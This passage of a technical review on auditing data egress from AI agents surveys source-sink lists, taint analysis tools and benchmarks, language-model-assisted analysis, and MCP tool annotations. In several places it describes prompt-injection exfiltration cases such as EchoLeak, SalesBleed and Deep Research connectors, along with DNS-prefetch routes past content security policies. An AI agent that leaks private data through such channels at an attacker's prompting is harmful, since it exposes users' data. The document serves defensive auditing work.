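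SuSi also became harder to use. Kreyssig, Riom and colleagues (2025) needed a list of sensitive sinks for *Deserialization Gadget Chains are not a Pathological Problem in Android*, a study of attacks in which a crafted object makes an app run unintended code. They planned to run SuSi on a recent version of Android but could not build it, because they could not find the old version of another analysis tool that it depends on. Instead, they studied Android 15 using the list SuSi had produced for Android 4.2. Samhi and colleagues had run SuSi on Android 11, so others may still be able to get it working.

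To make up for the list's age, they added methods that Android's source code marks as requiring a permission. The old list supplied 2,948 methods and the permission marks supplied 932. Together they came to 3,878 distinct methods, so only two appeared in both. This may be partly because Android changed so much between the two versions, but it also fits the earlier finding that permissions are a poor guide to sinks.

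### Every way a browser can send a request

On the web, the counterpart of an Android sink is any feature that makes the browser send a request. Researchers began listing these features to protect privacy. Advertisers recognise people across websites through cookies, small pieces of data that a browser stores and attaches to its requests. Many browsers and extensions try to block such requests or remove the cookies. A blocker must catch every kind of request, because trackers can switch to any kind it misses.

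Franken, Van Goethem and Joosen (2018), in *Who Left Open the Cookie Jar?*, wanted to test these blockers but found that no complete list of request-sending features existed. They built one from browser makers' test suites, a shared suite from the web's standards body, and an existing project that collected ways for HTML to trigger requests, then compared it with several browser specifications. The list included 196 HTML methods. It also covered response headers (instructions a server sends with a page), redirects, JavaScript, scripts inside PDF files, and two features that let a site store pages for offline use.

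For each method, they generated a test page and opened it in a browser whose traffic passed through a proxy, which recorded whether a request went out and whether it carried a cookie. This let them test browsers without reading the source code, which runs to millions of lines and is sometimes secret. They tested seven browsers and 46 extensions, and found at least one way past each extension and built-in protection. For example, Firefox's tracking protection blocked 46 of the 51 HTML requests that the browser otherwise sent, and Opera's ad blocker blocked 52 of 58.

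Only some of these failures came from an incomplete list. Many extensions watched for addresses beginning with "http" or "https" and so missed WebSockets, a type of connection whose addresses begin with "ws". Many extensions were also notified of requests from one of the offline features but let them through, because the requests had no browser tab number and the extensions treated them as the browser's own background requests. Developers who knew about Chrome's PDF reader still could not have blocked its requests, because the reader was itself an extension and Chrome did not let one extension inspect another's traffic. Each exit on a list therefore needs a test, because people can know about an exit and still fail to block it.

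Franken and colleagues also checked their list for gaps by visiting 160,059 pages on 10,000 popular websites, recording every host name lookup, and searching for lookups that matched no request they had captured. Such a lookup could mean that the page had used a feature missing from the list. At first, 4,701 pages produced unexplained lookups, mostly because the researchers had closed the pages before they finished loading. When they waited longer, 865 pages still did. Most of the remaining lookups came from DNS prefetching, in which a browser looks up host names before anyone clicks a link. The rest came from requests cut off when the browser closed.

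They took this as evidence that their list was complete. It was good evidence for their purpose, because a host-name lookup carries no cookie. In an egress audit, however, the lookups they set aside count as an exit, as in SalesBleed, where data left Agentforce inside host names. The check also covered only features that popular sites used in 2018, so it would have missed any browser feature that none of those pages used.

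### Exits that the page's policy does not govern

EchoLeak evaded Copilot's content security policy through a relay on a permitted domain. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) showed that data could also escape without a permitted domain. The paper applied the strictest policy that still lets a page run its own scripts, and assumed that the attacker could run a script on the page. The script adds a link whose host name is the user's cookie followed by the attacker's domain. The browser looks up that name in advance, in case the user clicks the link, and the attacker's name server receives the cookie.

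No version of the content security policy standard covered host-name lookups. Browsers also fetched whole pages and files in advance, and several did so even when the policy forbade loading them. All 12 desktop and mobile browsers in the study leaked data in some way, including the nine that supported content security policies. Fetching files in advance could also let the attacker's server send data back one bit at a time, because the page's script could tell whether each fetch had succeeded.

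These browsers are now more than ten years old, and their behaviour may have changed, but the study is still a useful guide to what auditors forget. Browser makers added prefetching to make pages load faster, and any list of the resources a page requests would omit it. A chat window that removes images but displays links could leak in the same way without a click, if the browser looks up the links' host names in advance.

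Van Acker and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about what the policy was for. The Mozilla researchers who first proposed it promised it would keep visitors' data from going to unauthorised hosts. On the standards group's mailing list, one participant wrote that "we're never going to plug all the exfiltration vectors", while an editor of the specification preferred not to give up on preventing exfiltration. Other researchers had built security tools that relied on the policy to stop leaks. Auditors can make the same error by treating a control as an egress block when its makers designed it mainly for something else.

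### Sinks for injected scripts

Browsers also have a list of sinks for a different danger, script injection, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. The list is part of Trusted Types, a browser feature that protects against such attacks. It covers operations that can turn text into running code, such as passing a string to the function `eval` or writing it into a page through the property `innerHTML`. When a site turns the feature on, the browser rejects ordinary strings at these points and accepts only values that have passed through rules the site has defined.

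Trusted Types covers sinks where untrusted text can come in and run, whereas an egress sink is one where private data can go out. Van Acker and colleagues separate the two steps in a typical attack, in which an injected script reads the user's cookie and then sends it away in the address of an image. Trusted Types guards the first step. Its list omits setting an image's address because an image cannot run code, yet image addresses carried the data out in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Calling `eval` can run untrusted text but sends nothing by itself. `innerHTML` is both kinds of sink, because the text written into the page can contain either a script or an image.

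Many published sink lists cover injection sinks, because software companies worry most about attackers running code on their machines. For an egress audit, such a list contains many irrelevant entries and omits some of the most common egress sinks.

### Lists inferred by language models

Recent work on writing sink lists automatically also focuses mainly on injection sinks. GitHub's code analyser, CodeQL, comes with hand-written lists for common libraries. Dutta, Lahiri and Garbervetsky (2021), who describe writing such specifications as "more of an art than a science", combined these lists with machine learning for JavaScript in *InspectJS*. They found many sinks that the lists lacked or that CodeQL had failed to detect.

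SuSi and CoDoC needed hundreds of hand-labelled examples. A language model is already trained on a great deal of code and documentation, so researchers can ask it what a method does. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2025) does this for Java programs. The model gives each method that a project uses one of three labels: source, sink or neither. IRIS inserts the labels into ready-made CodeQL queries, and CodeQL searches the project for paths from a source to a sink. The model then reviews these paths and discards those it classifies as false alarms.

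With GPT-4, IRIS found 55 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark of real Java projects, while CodeQL with its own lists found 27. IRIS also raised fewer false alarms. Its final review can only remove findings, so the extra vulnerabilities must come from the earlier steps, where the model's labels replace the hand-written lists. But IRIS's documentation gives results for 121 projects, so even at one known vulnerability per project, the model's labels led to fewer than half of them. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of some of these vulnerabilities, since they were already public.

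GPT-4 is an old model, and later work has varied how much of the task the model does. *Less Is More* (2026) compares IRIS with QLCoder, a system in which the model writes the entire CodeQL query. QLCoder succeeded on 53% of the same benchmark, but it did worse when the model could compile and run queries without limit. *Less Is More* argues that both results support giving the model a narrow task. *vEcho* (2026) instead criticises IRIS for examining each project only once and keeping no memory. When IRIS confirms a vulnerability, it does not look for similar ones elsewhere in the code.

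A model can also invent a sink or misjudge a method from its name. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) presents AdaTaint, a system that tries to prevent this. The model proposes sources and sinks from a project's code, documentation and change history. AdaTaint then checks each proposal against facts it can establish from the program, and feeds the analyser's results back to the model for another round. The history and documentation help find sinks specific to one project, which no general list would contain.

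None of these results measures recall for sinks. Researchers count the vulnerabilities a system finds, so a sink that the model overlooks doesn't lower the count unless one of the known vulnerabilities uses it. SuSi's figures, despite their weaknesses, do measure recall for sinks, which is what an egress auditor would want to know.

Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, came closest to separating the effect of the list from that of the analysis. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash tools for reading the code of Android apps and had it look for leaks without giving it a list of sources and sinks. They then compared its findings on five real apps with those of FlowDroid, a widely used taint analyser. To make the comparison fair, they first added every source and sink the model had found to FlowDroid's list. The model still reported 17 flows that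 FlowDroid did not, and two experts who examined the code by hand confirmed 16 of them.

The model missed several flows that FlowDroid reported, and Miazzo and colleagues could not calculate recall for either tool because they had no complete record of the leaks in these apps. To guard against invented flows, they ran the model five times on each app and kept only the flows that appeared in at least three runs, which discarded some that later proved real. An auditor who uses a model to list an agent's sinks faces the same choice. When the aim is to miss nothing, it makes more sense to keep every sink that appears in any run and check the doubtful ones by hand.

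The 16 extra leaks also show that a longer list is not enough. One app obtained its source method through reflection, meaning that it looked up the method by name at run time. FlowDroid had the method on its list but could not recognise the call, so it never began to trace the data.

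## How does taint analysis trace a leak, and how many does it miss?

Even with a complete list of sources and sinks, a taint analysis still has to follow the data through every variable, object and function call between them. If it loses track of the data at any step, it misses the leak. On 39 real malware apps, one of the best-known Android analysers found 14% of the documented leaks with its own list and about half with a list tailored to each app.

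### Ten lines of code

Suppose one tool in an agent's suite looks up a document's main terms on a website. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
1   def look_up_terms(path, site):
2       doc = Document()
3       doc.text = read_file(path)
4       doc.title = "untitled"
5       note = doc.text
6       query = main_terms(note)
7       note = "finished"
8       address = site + "?q=" + query
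9       page = http_get(address)
10      return note
```

The list includes `read_file` as a source of private data and the argument of `http_get` as a sink. On line 3, the analysis taints `doc.text`. Line 4 stores a constant in `doc.title`, which stays clean if the analysis tracks each field of an object separately. An analysis that tainted all of `doc` would raise a false alarm if the program later sent out only the title.

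Line 5 copies the text, and the copy is tainted too. On line 6, the analysis taints the parameter of `main_terms` and follows the taint through the function's code to its result. Line 7 overwrites `note` with a constant, which removes the taint from `note` but not from `query`. Line 8 joins three pieces of text, and one tainted piece is enough to taint the whole address. On line 9 the address reaches the sink, so the analysis reports a leak that starts on line 3 and passes through lines 5, 6 and 8. Even if the list also named the return value as a sink, line 10 would cause no alarm, because `note` no longer holds any of the document.

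A static analysis applies these rules without running the code, so it has to account for every path the code could take. Where the code branches, a typical analyser keeps a taint if either branch produced it. In a loop, it repeats the rules until they add no new taints. *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim, 2018) points out that no static analysis can settle every case exactly, so every tool must approximate. Assuming too many flows causes false alarms, and assuming too few causes missed leaks.

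### What FlowDroid adds

Android apps are harder to trace than these ten lines. *FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) presents a static analyser built to handle their complications. It attaches taints to access paths, each a variable followed by a chain of fields, such as `doc.text`. By default a path can be up to five fields long, and a taint on a path covers everything reachable through it. The analyser treats arrays more coarsely, tainting the whole array if one element is tainted.

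Two variables can also refer to the same object. Suppose the tool had a line `copy = doc` after line 2, and line 6 used `copy.text` instead of `note`. Tracing forward from line 3 would follow only `doc.text` and miss the leak. So whenever private data goes into a field or an array, FlowDroid searches backwards for other names of the same object and traces those forward as well. It also records which statement put the data there, so it would not report a leak if the tool had sent `copy.text` to the website before line 3, when the object did not yet hold the document.

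The order of events is another problem, because an Android app has no main function that runs from start to finish. The operating system calls the app's methods when the user opens a screen, presses a button or returns to the app. In an example by Arzt and colleagues, one method reads a password from a text box when the app restarts, and another sends it in a text message when the user presses a button. Nothing in the app's code calls one after the other. FlowDroid therefore generates an artificial main method that covers every order in which Android might call them. It also reads the app's layout files, since the link between a button and its method may appear only there. An agent's tools have no fixed order either, because the model chooses which to call next.

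Finally, most apps rely heavily on library code. Analysing all of it along with each app would take too long and make the results less precise, so FlowDroid has short rules for common operations. For example, adding a tainted item to a set taints the whole set. FlowDroid cannot analyse native code, so it also has rules for the most common native methods. For other native methods, it treats the result and all the arguments as tainted if any input is tainted.

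### Tracking data while the program runs

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *TaintDroid*, took the dynamic approach and changed Android itself, so that the phone tracks private data while apps run. TaintDroid stores a 32-bit tag next to each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data, such as location or phone number. Its rules resemble those in the ten-line example. Storing a constant clears the tag, and copying a value copies the tag. When an instruction computes $a$ from $b$ and $c$, the result gets the labels of both:

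$$\tau(a) \leftarrow \tau(b) \cup \tau(c)$$

Here $\tau$ is the set of labels on a variable. When an app sends labelled data over the network, TaintDroid logs the labels, the app and the destination.

To keep the phone usable, TaintDroid tracks data less precisely in some places. It keeps one tag for each array, each file and, in its original design, each message between apps. For native code, it tags the result afterwards, usually by combining the tags of the inputs, and does not monitor the code as it runs. TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy test by less than 32%.

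TaintDroid monitors an app as it runs, so it doesn't have to predict which code a call will reach. It also observes the real destination, which a static analyser often can't work out. But it can only report leaks that occur during the run. Arzt and colleagues add that a tester would need many runs to exercise most of an app, and that some malware detects monitoring and hides its malicious behaviour.

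In 2010, Enck and colleagues ran TaintDroid on 30 popular apps and found that 15 sent the user's location to advertising servers. Two thirds of the apps used private data suspiciously. Nobody knew how many leaks the apps contained, so the study could not measure what share of them TaintDroid missed.

### Where the taint gets lost

A static analyser follows taint from one function into another using a call graph, a map of which functions can call which. If the graph lacks a call that really happens, the analyser stops tracing the taint there and misses everything the called function does, including any request it sends. A call graph is sound if it includes every possible call. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) is a study of this property.

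Reflection is a common cause of such gaps. FlowDroid can resolve a reflective call only if the method's name appears in the code as fixed text. If the program assembles the name while running, FlowDroid can't determine which method is called. A host application that picks a tool's function by the name the model wrote is hard to analyse for the same reason.

Library rules are also incomplete. *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that FlowDroid's rules were accurate for every Android method that the standard benchmarks used, but did not cover methods that Google Play apps used. These gaps led to both missed leaks and false alarms.

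Storage also breaks the trail, because when a program writes private data to a file and reads it back a day later, the variable that carried the taint no longer exists. TaintDroid saves the tag alongside the file. Memory cards normally used a format that couldn't store these tags, so Enck and colleagues had to make Android accept another one. Because the tag covers the whole file, one private line taints everything else in it. A static analyser must either work out that the write and the later read involve the same file or treat every file as a source.

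Implicit flows escape the rules altogether. Suppose the tool contained these lines:

```python
if "merger" in doc.text:
    address = site + "?q=1"
else:
    address = site + "?q=0"
```

Both addresses consist of constants and the site's name, so neither carries a taint. The requested address still reveals whether the document mentions a merger, and a program that repeated such tests could send out the whole text bit by bit. TaintDroid does not taint the result of a comparison, and Enck and colleagues call implicit flows like this one a fundamental limitation of their method. For FlowDroid, Arzt and colleagues assumed that attackers would not use implicit flows, which they considered reasonable for the malware of the time. Later versions can track them, but Zhang and colleagues explain that the analyser must then taint everything that depends on the condition, and much of that reveals nothing.

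### Scores on artificial apps

To measure recall, researchers need programs whose leaks they already know. Arzt and colleagues wrote DroidBench, a set of 39 small apps that each test a particular difficulty. FlowDroid reached 93% recall and 86% precision on it, excluding implicit flows, while IBM's commercial analyser AppScan Source found only about half of the leaks. But the same team had written both FlowDroid and DroidBench, and other teams soon tuned their tools to the benchmark. By January 2015, so many tools scored well that Eric Bodden's *Time for new challenges* (2015) announced a larger version with 120 cases.

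Pauck and colleagues questioned how researchers had scored such tests. Many had counted the leaks a tool reported in an app and compared that with the number in the app's documentation. A tool that missed the real leak and reported a false one would be scored as correct. The documentation could also be wrong, and for one DroidBench app it listed a leak that did not exist. For real apps, where nobody knew the right number, researchers often treated more reports as a better result, which rewards false alarms.

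ReproDroid is a system that runs every taint analysis tool on the same question and checks the exact source and sink of each reported flow. A comparison of six tools used it on 265 apps, 30 of them real. Most earlier results held up, but four of the tools lacked a promised feature or fell short of their published accuracy.

DroidBench had other problems that ReproDroid could not fix. *BenchPress* (Mitra, Ranganath and Narkar, 2019) rebuilt DroidBench's apps for newer versions of Android, and 32 of the 201 that built successfully crashed. The original files of those 32 apps also crashed, even on the Android version they were written for, so it is unclear whether their documented leaks can ever occur.

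### Scores on real malware

*TaintBench* (Luo, Pauck and colleagues) replaced the artificial apps with 39 real Android malware apps. It documents 203 expected flows, each with its source, sink and intermediate steps. It also lists 46 flows that a naive tool might report but should not. The automatic scoring could not distinguish some flows whose sources and sinks looked identical in the code, which left 186 expected flows to score.

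Luo and colleagues tested two versions each of FlowDroid and Amandroid, another widely cited analyser, with several lists of sources and sinks. These included the default list that came with the tool, a benchmark list of every source and sink in the documented flows, and a separate list for each app of only those that occur in it.

| Version | Default list | Benchmark's list | List per app |
|---|---|---|---|
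| FlowDroid, April 2017 | 26 (14%) | 84 (45%) | 102 (55%) |
| FlowDroid, January 2019 | 16 (9%) | 41 (22%) | 43 (23%) |
| Amandroid, November 2017 | 2 (1%) | 31 (17%) | 31 (17%) |
| Amandroid, December 2018 | 5 (3%) | 6 (3%) | 6 (3%) |

The documented flows use 44 sources and 44 sinks. FlowDroid's default list contained 12 of the sources and 8 of the sinks, and adding the rest more than tripled the number of leaks it found. Luo and colleagues compiled the full list from the documented flows, which an auditor of an unfamiliar system would not have.

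On the third version of DroidBench, the older FlowDroid found 89 of 163 leaks (55%) with its default list of sources and sinks and 96 (59%) with a list matched to the benchmark. The difference was small even though the default list lacked more than half of DroidBench's sources and sinks, presumably because most of the leaks that FlowDroid could trace there used the same few methods. An evaluation on DroidBench alone could therefore understate how much the list matters.

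The rise from 84 leaks to 102 is odd because the shorter lists removed only entries that the app under test did not need. Luo and colleagues found a likely reason in the newer FlowDroid, which seemed to stop at the earlier sink when private data passed through one on its way to another. If a tool logged the address and then requested it, such an analyser might report the log but miss the request to the website. Adding a correct entry to a sink list can therefore hide a leak. An auditor could guard against this by also running the analysis with one sink at a time.

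The newer FlowDroid was faster, but it failed on nine of the 39 apps. In seven of those nine, it found no place to start the analysis, although the older version had. The newer Amandroid timed out on 11 apps. On DroidBench, the two FlowDroid versions differed by only one or two leaks, so developers who tested only on DroidBench would have seen little evidence of the newer version's failures.

Luo and colleagues then cut each app down to the code needed for a single flow. Across the four versions, the tools made 27 correct detections that they had missed in the full apps. The researchers took this as a sign that the full apps' call graphs had been incomplete. They also overwrote private data immediately after its source, as line 7 does to `note`. The tools still reported some of the leaks that this had removed, so the way they handle overwriting causes some false alarms.

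Real leaks also usually combine several features that make them hard to trace. Of the 203 flows, 175 involve more than one of the features that Luo and colleagues recorded, and some involve eight. About half pass through the app's lifecycle, and in about half the app adds private data to a longer text. DroidBench mostly tests one feature at a time. If an analyser handled each feature correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would trace only 66% of the flows that combine four features.

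Some details of the benchmark make the tools look better than they are. People found 149 of the expected flows by hand, and Luo and colleagues added the other 54 after checking what the tools had reported, so at least one tool had found each of those 54. Leaks that neither people nor tools found are missing from the count. In the worst case, the older FlowDroid found all 54 and all were among the 186, which would mean it found only 48 of the remaining 132, or 36%, even with a list per app. The real figure is probably between 36% and 55%. Luo and colleagues also had to leave out apps with deliberately scrambled code, which would be harder to trace.

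### How much of the loss comes from the list?

An analyser finds a leak only if its list contains both ends and it can trace the path between them. Its recall is therefore the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{both ends listed}) \times P(\text{traced} \mid \text{both ends listed})$$

For the older FlowDroid on Android TaintBench, this gives

$$\frac{26}{186} = \frac{26}{84} \times \frac{84}{186} \approx 0.31 \times 0.45 \approx 0.14.$$

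Perfect tracing with the default list would raise recall from 14% to 31%, while a perfect list with the existing tracing would raise it to 45%. The list is the better place to start, but neither improvement alone would find half of the leaks.

The 0.45 comes directly from the experiment, because the benchmark's list contains both ends of every flow. The 0.31 is an inference that assumes leaks with listed ends are as easy to trace as the others and that a longer list never hides a leak. The jump from 84 to 102 contradicts the second assumption. Using 102 instead of 84 changes the 0.31 to 0.25 and the 0.45 to 0.55, so the list's share of the loss is somewhat uncertain.

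The 0.31 also combines missing sources with missing sinks. A leak is missed if either its source or its sink isn't listed, so the share of leaks whose sink was on the list could be anywhere from 31% to 100%. FlowDroid's list had 27% of the sources and 18% of the sinks, but those percentages don't narrow the range, because malware must use the listed methods much more often than the missing ones. If it used them all equally often and paired them at random, only about 5% of leaks would have had both ends listed. An auditor of an agent can avoid missing sources by treating everything the agent can read as a source. This would produce more alarms, but only sinks could then be missing from the list.

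### Apps from the Play store

Zhang and colleagues used 25 apps from Google Play to test whether leaks are easier to find in ordinary apps than in malware, which hides them on purpose. Some let users log in, so the password must travel from the text box to the company's server. Others were known spyware that sent private data to its makers. The researchers therefore knew that certain flows existed, and they documented 82. They gave each tool up to three days and 256 gigabytes of memory per app.

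FlowDroid crashed on 11 of the 25 apps. In the other 14, it found expected flows in only two. It often failed to recognise the methods that Android calls in response to events. It also failed on reflection, and an add-on designed to resolve reflective calls did not help. Amandroid finished analysing 14 apps, but its results changed from run to run. On one app, four identical runs reported 0, 3, 28 and 43 flows, so Zhang and colleagues gave up on measuring its accuracy.

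These tests used FlowDroid 2.7.1 and Amandroid 3.2.0, the same newer versions that did so badly on Android TaintBench. The older versions might have done better, but a user who downloaded the latest release would have got these results. A report of zero flows looks the same whether the app is clean or the analysis failed.

### Websites and server code

Run-time tracking scales well on the web, where a browser can load pages automatically. In *25 Million Flows Later*, Lekies, Stock and Johns (2013) modified the Chromium browser so that every character in a string carries a byte recording where it came from. They were looking for script injection, so they tracked untrusted data, such as parts of a page's address, but the same method would work for private data being sent out.

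The browser visited 504,275 addresses on the 5,000 most popular sites and recorded about 24.5 million flows. Most are harmless, for example because the site encodes the text before using it. Lekies and colleagues therefore generated an attack for each suspicious flow and checked whether their script ran. This confirmed 6,167 distinct vulnerabilities, on 9.6% of the sites. The check removes false alarms, but it misses a real vulnerability if the generated attack fails. *DOM-XSS Detection via Webpage Interaction Fuzzing and URL Component Synthesis* (Sabino, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later project with a better way of building the attacks confirmed 83% more.

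Sabino and colleagues also measured some of what such studies miss when they only load a page and wait. They built a system that clicks, types and submits forms as a user might, and it found 15% more vulnerabilities than loading alone, so loading alone found at most 87% of the vulnerabilities. The system also worked out new parameters to add to a page's address, which triggered code that had not run before and exposed 20 more vulnerabilities. A tester who watches an agent's tools while they run has the same problem, because a leak that depends on an unusual argument appears only when somebody supplies that argument.

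*Study of JavaScript Static Analysis Tools for Vulnerability Detection in Node.js Packages* (2023) tested static analysers on 957 known vulnerabilities in server-side JavaScript. Many of these can be described by a source and a sink alone. The three best tools together missed at least 42.4% of the vulnerabilities. Their combined precision was 0.11%, or roughly 900 wrong reports for every right one. Pooling reports from several analysers raises recall, but few auditors could check that many reports by hand.

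### Language models as analysts

The newest results come from replacing the fixed rules with a language model. Miazzo and colleagues reported results on DroidBench and on five real apps, where their test found 16 leaks that FlowDroid had missed. Their model calls tools that turn an app back into readable code, look up methods by name and show where the code uses them. It then follows private data through the code much as a human analyst would, without handwritten rules about Android.

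Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 95% recall and 96% precision. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines, reached 89% recall and 87% precision. FlowDroid with default settings reached 42% recall and 83% precision. Luo and colleagues measured 55% recall for the 2017 version of FlowDroid on the same generation of DroidBench. Differences in version or scoring may explain the gap.

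The table gives the F1 score for some of the categories. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and a score of 1 means the tool made no mistakes.

| Kind of test | FlowDroid | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data passed between parts of an app | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Implicit flows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Reflection | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Native code | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
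| Several names for one object | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Code loaded while the app runs | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The largest gains come where earlier tools lost track of the taint. A model can often work out what a reflective call is meant to do, or recognise that a condition reveals a secret, without tainting everything nearby. It needed only one more tool to read an app's native code, which FlowDroid cannot do.

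These scores probably overstate how well the models would do elsewhere. DroidBench has been public since 2013, and comments in its source code describe the leaks, so the models may have seen the answers in training. FlowDroid also did far better on DroidBench than on real malware, and Miazzo and colleagues did not test the models on Android TaintBench. In the real apps, Gemini and FlowDroid each reported flows that the other missed, so an auditor would do best to run both and investigate every flow that either reports.

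Both models scored zero on code that an app loads while running. Such code may not be in the package the model analyzes. Run-time tracking like TaintDroid's is better suited to these cases because it can follow the data once the code has loaded.

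## How can the sinks of an agent's tools be enumerated?

Android researchers needed classifiers such as SuSi because Android had too many methods to sort by hand. An agent has far fewer tools, so an auditor can examine each one by reading its description, reading its source code, running it while recording its traffic, and inspecting the host application around it. Each of these steps finds sinks that the others miss.

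### Descriptions and annotations

Reading the tools' descriptions takes the least effort, because the host already has them. An MCP server can also supply annotations, which are optional hints about how a tool behaves, and two of them are relevant to egress. A developer sets `readOnlyHint` to true if the tool does not modify its environment, and `openWorldHint` to true if the tool may interact with outside entities. The MCP specification gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory store as an example of a closed one. Both hints default to the cautious value, so the host should assume that a tool without them can modify its environment and interact with outside entities.

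A read-only tool can still send data out. `fetch_url` and `web_search` would both qualify for the read-only hint, yet both send model-written text to another company. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes a similar problem in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, for which OpenAI accepted only connectors that offered exactly two functions, `search` and `fetch`. An agent with several such connectors could still put private data from one source into a query to another, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it do so.

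`openWorldHint` is closer to what an egress auditor needs, but it applies to the whole tool and does not identify the parameter or the recipient. It also depends on what the developer considers outside, and the owner may disagree. The developer of `create_event` could reasonably mark the tool as closed because it only adds entries to one calendar, even though the calendar server then emails the guests.

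The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's developer writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. A malicious developer can therefore mark a file-uploading tool as closed and read-only, and an honest developer can forget to update the annotations when the code changes.

Published counts show how often developers supply the hints, which is easier to measure than their accuracy. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They found that servers widely supply the annotation fields, but that these give only coarse hints about what a call does.

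Annotations were less common in 100 popular MCP projects on GitHub, where Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found them on only 325 of 1,856 tools (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*). About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% included any security restriction. One tool's entire description was "Convert a webpage to markdown", but its address parameter let an attacker make the server request pages from its own internal network. A later patch rejected private addresses to prevent this. A public address that belongs to an attacker would still pass the check, so the parameter remains an egress sink.

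The closest thing to a test of whether tool descriptions are accurate is *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. To offset the model's tendency to agree with the question, the researchers asked it once whether the description matched the code and once whether it did not, and settled conflicts with a further prompt. They found a mismatch in 9.9% of the tools. In most of these, the description overstated what the code does, which is harmless for egress. Their categories also include undeclared data flows, which they illustrate with a tool that searches local files and uploads the query to a remote server.

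The other 90% of descriptions do not necessarily reveal their tools' sinks. For example, "Reads a web page" matches the code of `fetch_url`, so this tool would count as consistent even though its description doesn't reveal the sink.

Even a correct hint has no effect if the host ignores it. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses annotations when deciding whether to ask the user for approval. Two widely used libraries for connecting agents to MCP servers, LangChain's adapters and mcp-use, leave it to developers to add an approval step.

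An auditor can still use hints to add tools to the list of possible sinks. A tool goes on the list if its description mentions sending, or if `openWorldHint` is true or missing. A false hint isn't enough to leave a tool off, so the auditor first checks that tool by another method.

### Searching the source code

With the source code, an auditor can search for the low-level operations that send data, then trace backwards to see which tool parameters feed them. These operations include web requests, host-name lookups, commands run in a new process, browser navigation, and writes to files that others can read. A simplified version of the office assistant's search tool might look like this:

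```python
1   def web_search(query):
2       log.info("search: " + query)
3       page = http_get(SEARCH_SITE, params={"q": query})
4       return results_from(page)
```

The search finds `http_get` on line 3. One of its arguments contains the tool's `query` parameter, so `query` is a sink. The model can write anything it has read into that parameter, so the auditor doesn't need to know where the text came from. Line 2 may also contain a sink, depending on where the logs go.

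An auditor can see from a tool's code that data leaves the tool without seeing who ultimately receives it. For example, the code of `create_event` would contain a request to the company's own calendar server, which is inside the trusted boundary. That server then sends the invitations, and the auditor may never read its code.

Searching code for risky patterns without tracing what data reaches them produces many false alarms. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers for eight kinds of weakness and checked a sample of the findings by hand. For web requests to unchecked addresses, 30 of 42 findings were real. For command injection, only 7 of 42 were real, because the danger depends on whether outside text reaches the command.

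In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) tried to add this missing context with AgentSecGraph. The system first lists every operation that might have a sensitive effect. It then checks whether each operation depends on an input, such as a tool's parameter, and whether it has safeguards, such as an allowlist or a permission check. If the code overwrites the parameter with a constant before using it, AgentSecGraph drops the dependency.

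Cui ran it on 67 open-source agent projects with 37,542 source files. It listed 23,866 candidate operations in under an hour on a laptop. For the categories that matter most here, the table gives the share of operations it found to depend on an input.

| Kind of operation | Candidates | Dependency recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84% |
| Reading files | 4,182 | 65% |
| Network access | 1,157 | 48% |
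| Sending messages or email | 164 | 43% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 2% |
| All 12 categories | 23,866 | 41% |

File operations account for nearly three quarters of the recovered dependencies. AgentSecGraph recovered a dependency for only 17% of the 7,253 candidates involving network access, messages, external tools and browser control. It therefore gave the least information about several of the operations most likely to send data out.

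These percentages are shares of the operations that AgentSecGraph listed, so they don't measure recall, which would also account for operations it missed. If a listed operation has no recorded dependency, it may use only constants, or the analysis may have failed to trace the dependency. The 2% for browser control could reflect either.

The second explanation is likely for many calls to external tools. AgentSecGraph traces data only locally, not through a whole program, and it traces JavaScript and TypeScript less well than Python. Agent frameworks often register tools while the program runs, which interrupts this tracing just as reflection does on Android. Cui prepared an inventory of 344 operations in two projects that could have been used to measure recovery, but reported no result because independent reviewers had not finished labelling it.

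Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 projects, using isolated runs and stand-ins for the real external effects. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards or limits on their use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many candidates are dangerous. Behaviours with safeguards can still be relevant to an egress audit. For example, an email tool that asks for confirmation may not be vulnerable, but it belongs on the list because it can still send data out.

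### From the model's output to a dangerous call

AgentSecGraph traces backward from sensitive operations, while *TaintP2X*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues presented in April 2026, traces forward from the model's output. Its system treats that output as untrusted, since an attacker may have influenced it, and follows it through the application's code to 236 known sink functions. The list of sources has 97 entries, covering the main model providers and the common libraries that call them. Many developers wrap these calls in their own functions, so the system uses a language model to find these wrappers in the surrounding code and add them to the list.

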